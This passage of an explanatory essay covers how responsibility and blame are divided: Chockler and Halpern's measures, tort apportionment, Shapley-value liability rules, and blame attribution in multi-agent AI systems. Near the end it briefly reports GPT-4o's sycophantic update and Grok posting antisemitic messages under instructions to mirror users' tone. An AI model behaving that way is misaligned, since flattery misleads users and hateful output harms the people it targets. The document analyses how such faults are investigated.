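Neither measure matches every intuition. Chockler and Halpern concede that someone who voted with the majority in a 100–99 election may feel less responsible than the only voter in a 1–0 election, although both have a degree of responsibility of 1. They mention that Halpern was working on a definition that would use the Shapley value to distinguish such cases.

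The degree also depends on which changes the analyst regards as possible. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a vote in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one. If the first voter can split the votes evenly, the second has a degree of 1/2, because a 500–500 split would make the single vote decisive. If the first voter has to cast all 1,000 votes together, the single vote can never change the result.

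Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as the others to have the bullet, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

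This definition requires somebody to decide which knowledge counts. In another example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 based on what she knew, but high based on what she would have known if she had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. Chockler and Halpern leave it to lawyers to argue about which to use. They also deliberately leave out people's intentions and available alternatives, though they think moral judgements need both.

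### How courts deal with shared harm

Courts have to assign responsibility for joint harm whether or not philosophers agree on a measure. Tort law, which covers compensation for wrongful harm, often doesn't try to divide harm by causation where the causes can't be separated. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, proposes that a court first divide the damages by causation as far as the evidence allows. The court then apportions each part that can't be divided further according to the parties' responsibility.

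Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, quote an example in which A parks a car in a dangerous place and B carelessly crashes into it. While B is standing in the road to inspect the damage, C carelessly runs into B. If the damage to B's car comes to $10,000 and B's injuries to $90,000, the court can separate out the $10,000 and leave C out of it, because C had nothing to do with the damage to the car. But A, B and C all helped to cause the injuries, and no evidence would show how much of the $90,000 each of them caused. The court therefore assigns each a percentage of the $90,000, based partly on how aware each person was of the risk.

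These percentages are judgements about conduct. Two juries could agree on every fact about the accident and still choose different ones.

Sometimes a victim can be paid in full before anyone settles how to divide liability among the wrongdoers. Under joint and several liability, the victim may claim the whole amount from any one wrongdoer, who can then seek contributions from the others. Chockler and Halpern give the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, when either rock alone would have broken it. Each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2, but if Billy has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

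French law has a similar rule, according to Bruno Deffains's introduction to a reprint of Ferey and Dehez's paper. Liable parties who have paid the victim divide the cost among themselves by the gravity of each one's fault and its causal role. If nobody was at fault, they divide it by causal role alone or, failing that, equally. The equal split is openly a convention for cases where the evidence doesn't support any other division.

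### Using the Shapley value to divide damages

In *How to share joint liability*, Dehez and Ferey (2013) proposed a formula for dividing liability among wrongdoers, based on both causation and misconduct. Their later paper applies it to successive injuries. Suppose a careless motorist causes a pedestrian €20,000 of harm, and a surgeon's mistake then adds €40,000. Without the motorist, the pedestrian would not have been in hospital and the surgeon would have caused no harm.

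Ferey and Dehez say each wrongdoer should pay at least the damage he would have caused alone, and at most the damage he added to what the others would have caused. The motorist therefore pays between €20,000 and €60,000, and the surgeon between nothing and €40,000. The Shapley value splits the €40,000 of additional damage equally, so the motorist pays €40,000 and the surgeon €20,000.

A court can replace the equal split with weights that reflect misconduct. If it considers the surgeon three times as much at fault, the surgeon pays three quarters of the €40,000, and each of them pays €30,000 in total.

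For successive injuries like these, every set of weights gives a division within the limits, and every division within the limits can be produced by some set of weights. Ferey and Dehez regard this as a strength, because it matches the two steps of the *Restatement*. But it also means that the facts about causation set only the limits, and the court's view of fault determines the division within them. The surgeon's €30,000 payment therefore reflects how the court judged the surgeon's conduct, not how much of the harm the surgeon caused.

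The method also requires the court to have already decided who acted wrongfully, since only wrongdoers (and sometimes the victim) take part in the division. The court must know how much damage each stage added. It must also assume that no later injury would have occurred unless all the earlier ones had.

That last assumption can change the bills considerably. Suppose the hospital then carelessly causes an infection that adds another €30,000:

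| | Motorist | Surgeon | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| The infection would not have happened without the surgeon's mistake | €50,000 | €30,000 | €10,000 |
| The infection would have happened anyway once the patient was in hospital | €55,000 | €20,000 | €15,000 |

Both rows use the Shapley value with equal weights. Which row applies is a question of fact. Medical evidence could help to answer it, but nobody can rerun the patient's stay without the surgeon's mistake. Software is easier to study in this respect, because investigators can often repeat a run with one part changed.

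The model also excludes cases like the two simultaneous gunshots, where either act alone would have caused the harm. Ferey and Dehez treat those cases in a separate paper, *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, again using the Shapley value to assess each wrongdoer's contribution.

### Blame among several AI agents

Many AI systems now consist of several agents, which are programs that take actions and pass work to one another. When such a system fails, developers want to know which agent to fix. Researchers often call this assigning "blame", but they usually mean giving an agent a score for lost performance, which doesn't imply that the agent had any duty or knowledge.

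Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compared several rules for dividing blame among agents. The total to divide is the difference between the best result the agents could have achieved together and the result they did achieve. To measure how much a group of agents could have improved the result, they assume that the group acts as well as possible while the other agents behave as they did before.

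In one of their tests, four agents all choose the wrong action, and the system succeeds only if at least m of them choose the right one. If failure costs 60, the rules assign the following total amounts of blame:

| Rule | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| What each agent could have fixed alone | 240 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf index | 30 | 90 | 90 | 30 |
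| Average participation | 60 | 44 | 20 | 4 |

The second rule assigns the whole loss to each of the four agents if one alone could have prevented the failure, but assigns no blame if two were needed. The paper's own rule, average participation, never assigns more than 60 in total, but it leaves most of the loss unassigned when the agents need to coordinate closely.

The Shapley value always assigns exactly 60, but it can punish an agent for doing better. Here is a small example with two agents, where the numbers are the system's score:

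| | B acts as it does now | B changes its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A's old behaviour | 0 | 100 |
| A's new behaviour | 10 | 10 |

B isn't going to change, so A improves the score from 0 to 10 by adopting the new behaviour. But A's blame under the Shapley value rises from 5 to 45. B got most of the blame under the old behaviour because it could have eliminated the whole loss alone. Under the new behaviour, neither can improve the score alone, so they split the blame for the remaining loss of 90 equally.

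Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no rule can avoid this while dividing the loss exactly, treating equal agents equally and giving no blame to agents that make no difference. Doron-Arad and Mossel found a similar conflict for human creators, but it disappears if people give up additivity. One rule that works without additivity splits the value equally among everyone who could have contributed to any version of the work.

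Triantafyllou and colleagues also require that an agent not get more blame merely because the investigator is unsure how the agents behave, a requirement closer to ordinary ideas about blame. In their experiments, using a best guess about the agents' behaviour typically gave an agent too much blame. Assigning each agent the lowest plausible amount avoided this, but left more of the loss unassigned as the uncertainty grew.

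### How far do the rules agree in practice?

*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Shapley value with removing or changing one agent at a time, in teams of language-model agents that planned tasks, did research and wrote code. The two methods' rankings of the agents had average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, depending on how the researchers intervened on an agent. On a set of office tasks, where two agents had the same role, the correlations were only 0.10 to 0.50, and removing one agent at a time again undervalued the duplicates.

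The disagreement had little practical effect. When the researchers intervened on the agents in ranked order, they got similar results whichever rule they used for the ranking. The type of intervention mattered more. Removing agents gave most of the credit to coordinators, because the team could not function without them, while swapping an agent's underlying model spread the credit more evenly.

A language model's predictions of what would happen without an agent were a poor substitute for removing the agent. In a planning game based on Minecraft, they were wrong in 30–52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted that the team would succeed when it failed.

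Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CASI*, seem to have found much weaker agreement when they divided credit for the value of advertisements among the five search queries that retrieved them. They replayed 1,200 requests with every combination of queries and calculated Shapley values from the results. They then compared these values with the credits from four rules applied to outcomes estimated by a program that needed less computation. On a scale where 1 means identical relative credit and 0 means no relation, the median scores were 0.42 for the Shapley value, 0.39 for testing each query alone, 0.38 for the Banzhaf index and 0.23 for removing each query in turn.

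However, the Shapley value would have scored 1 if the program that needs less computation had been accurate. Errors in that program's estimates therefore explain much of the gap. With a different program, the Shapley value and testing each query alone both scored about 0.60. The study is better evidence that credits are sensitive to estimation errors than that the rules themselves disagree.

### Finding the decisive mistake

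Other researchers look for the step where things went wrong instead of dividing the loss. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose using the Shapley value when a team succeeds and locating the first error when it fails. They haven't tested the proposal, but the distinction makes sense because they give a failed run a score of 0, which leaves nothing to share out, and a developer still needs to know what to repair.

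Researchers define the decisive mistake in more than one way. *CoLFA* (2026) describes two collections of failed runs used for testing. The first defines the decisive mistake as the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success. The second defines it as the earliest error that led to the failure and that no agent later corrected. The second collection also has a rule for delegated work. The agent that gave the instructions is at fault if they already contained the mistake, and the recipient is at fault if it departed from correct instructions. This rule is a simple standard of conduct, the kind a worth function leaves out.

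Investigators could test a claim under the first definition by correcting the step and rerunning the system. In practice, the labels may come from people who read the records. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced developers marked the responsible agent and step in each failed run, then discussed their differences until they all agreed. Their final agreement doesn't show that they would have agreed independently. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports substantial disagreement among human experts about which step caused a failure, and similar disagreement among a language model's repeated answers to the same question. It concludes that a failure need not have a single correct attribution.

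### What developers say after a fault

Developers rarely assign shares of blame when they explain real faults. OpenAI tested the effect of removing all the changes in the sycophantic GPT-4o update together when it withdrew the update. But its report gave no results from removing the changes one at a time, so its account of how they combined was a judgement.

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, gave a more specific explanation in July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. The company said it had run ablations and other experiments on Grok's instructions, and it named three lines as responsible. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

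This is a claim about removal effects, so outsiders with the same model and instructions could test it. xAI didn't publish the measurements, which would have shown whether any one line was enough or whether the posts required all three. xAI also said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. To establish that, it would have had to change the model as well as remove lines from the instructions, because a different model might have followed the same lines without posting anything antisemitic.

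A 2026 audit by Lu and colleagues did publish measurements. They examined MDTeamGPT, a team of AI agents that discusses medical cases, by replacing the model behind one agent at a time. Replacing the model behind the agent called the Specialist slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but improved the team's medical ethics score more than replacing any other agent's model did. Replacing the models behind the Specialist and two other agents together raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points without reducing accuracy. Removing agents didn't help, and removing three lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. So the roles were useful, but the models in some of them were not well suited to ethical questions.

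| Account | What it identified | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Several changes acting together | Judgement, plus removal of the whole update |
| xAI, 2025 | Three lines of instructions | Removal tests, without published results |
| Lu and colleagues, 2026 | Three agents in a medical team | Replacement tests, with published results |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, 2026 | One agent and one step in each failed run | Judgement by three people |

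These accounts identified something worth fixing without a share, and a share wouldn't have helped anyone decide whom to blame. If xAI had reported that one line accounted for 50% of the offensive posts, we still wouldn't know who wrote it, whether anybody tested it before release, or whether someone had warned that it was risky. An investigator would have to check the company's records and ask the people involved. OpenAI's admission that testers had raised concerns beforehand is better evidence about blame than any percentage for the thumbs-up signal would have been, because it is about what the company knew when it decided to launch.
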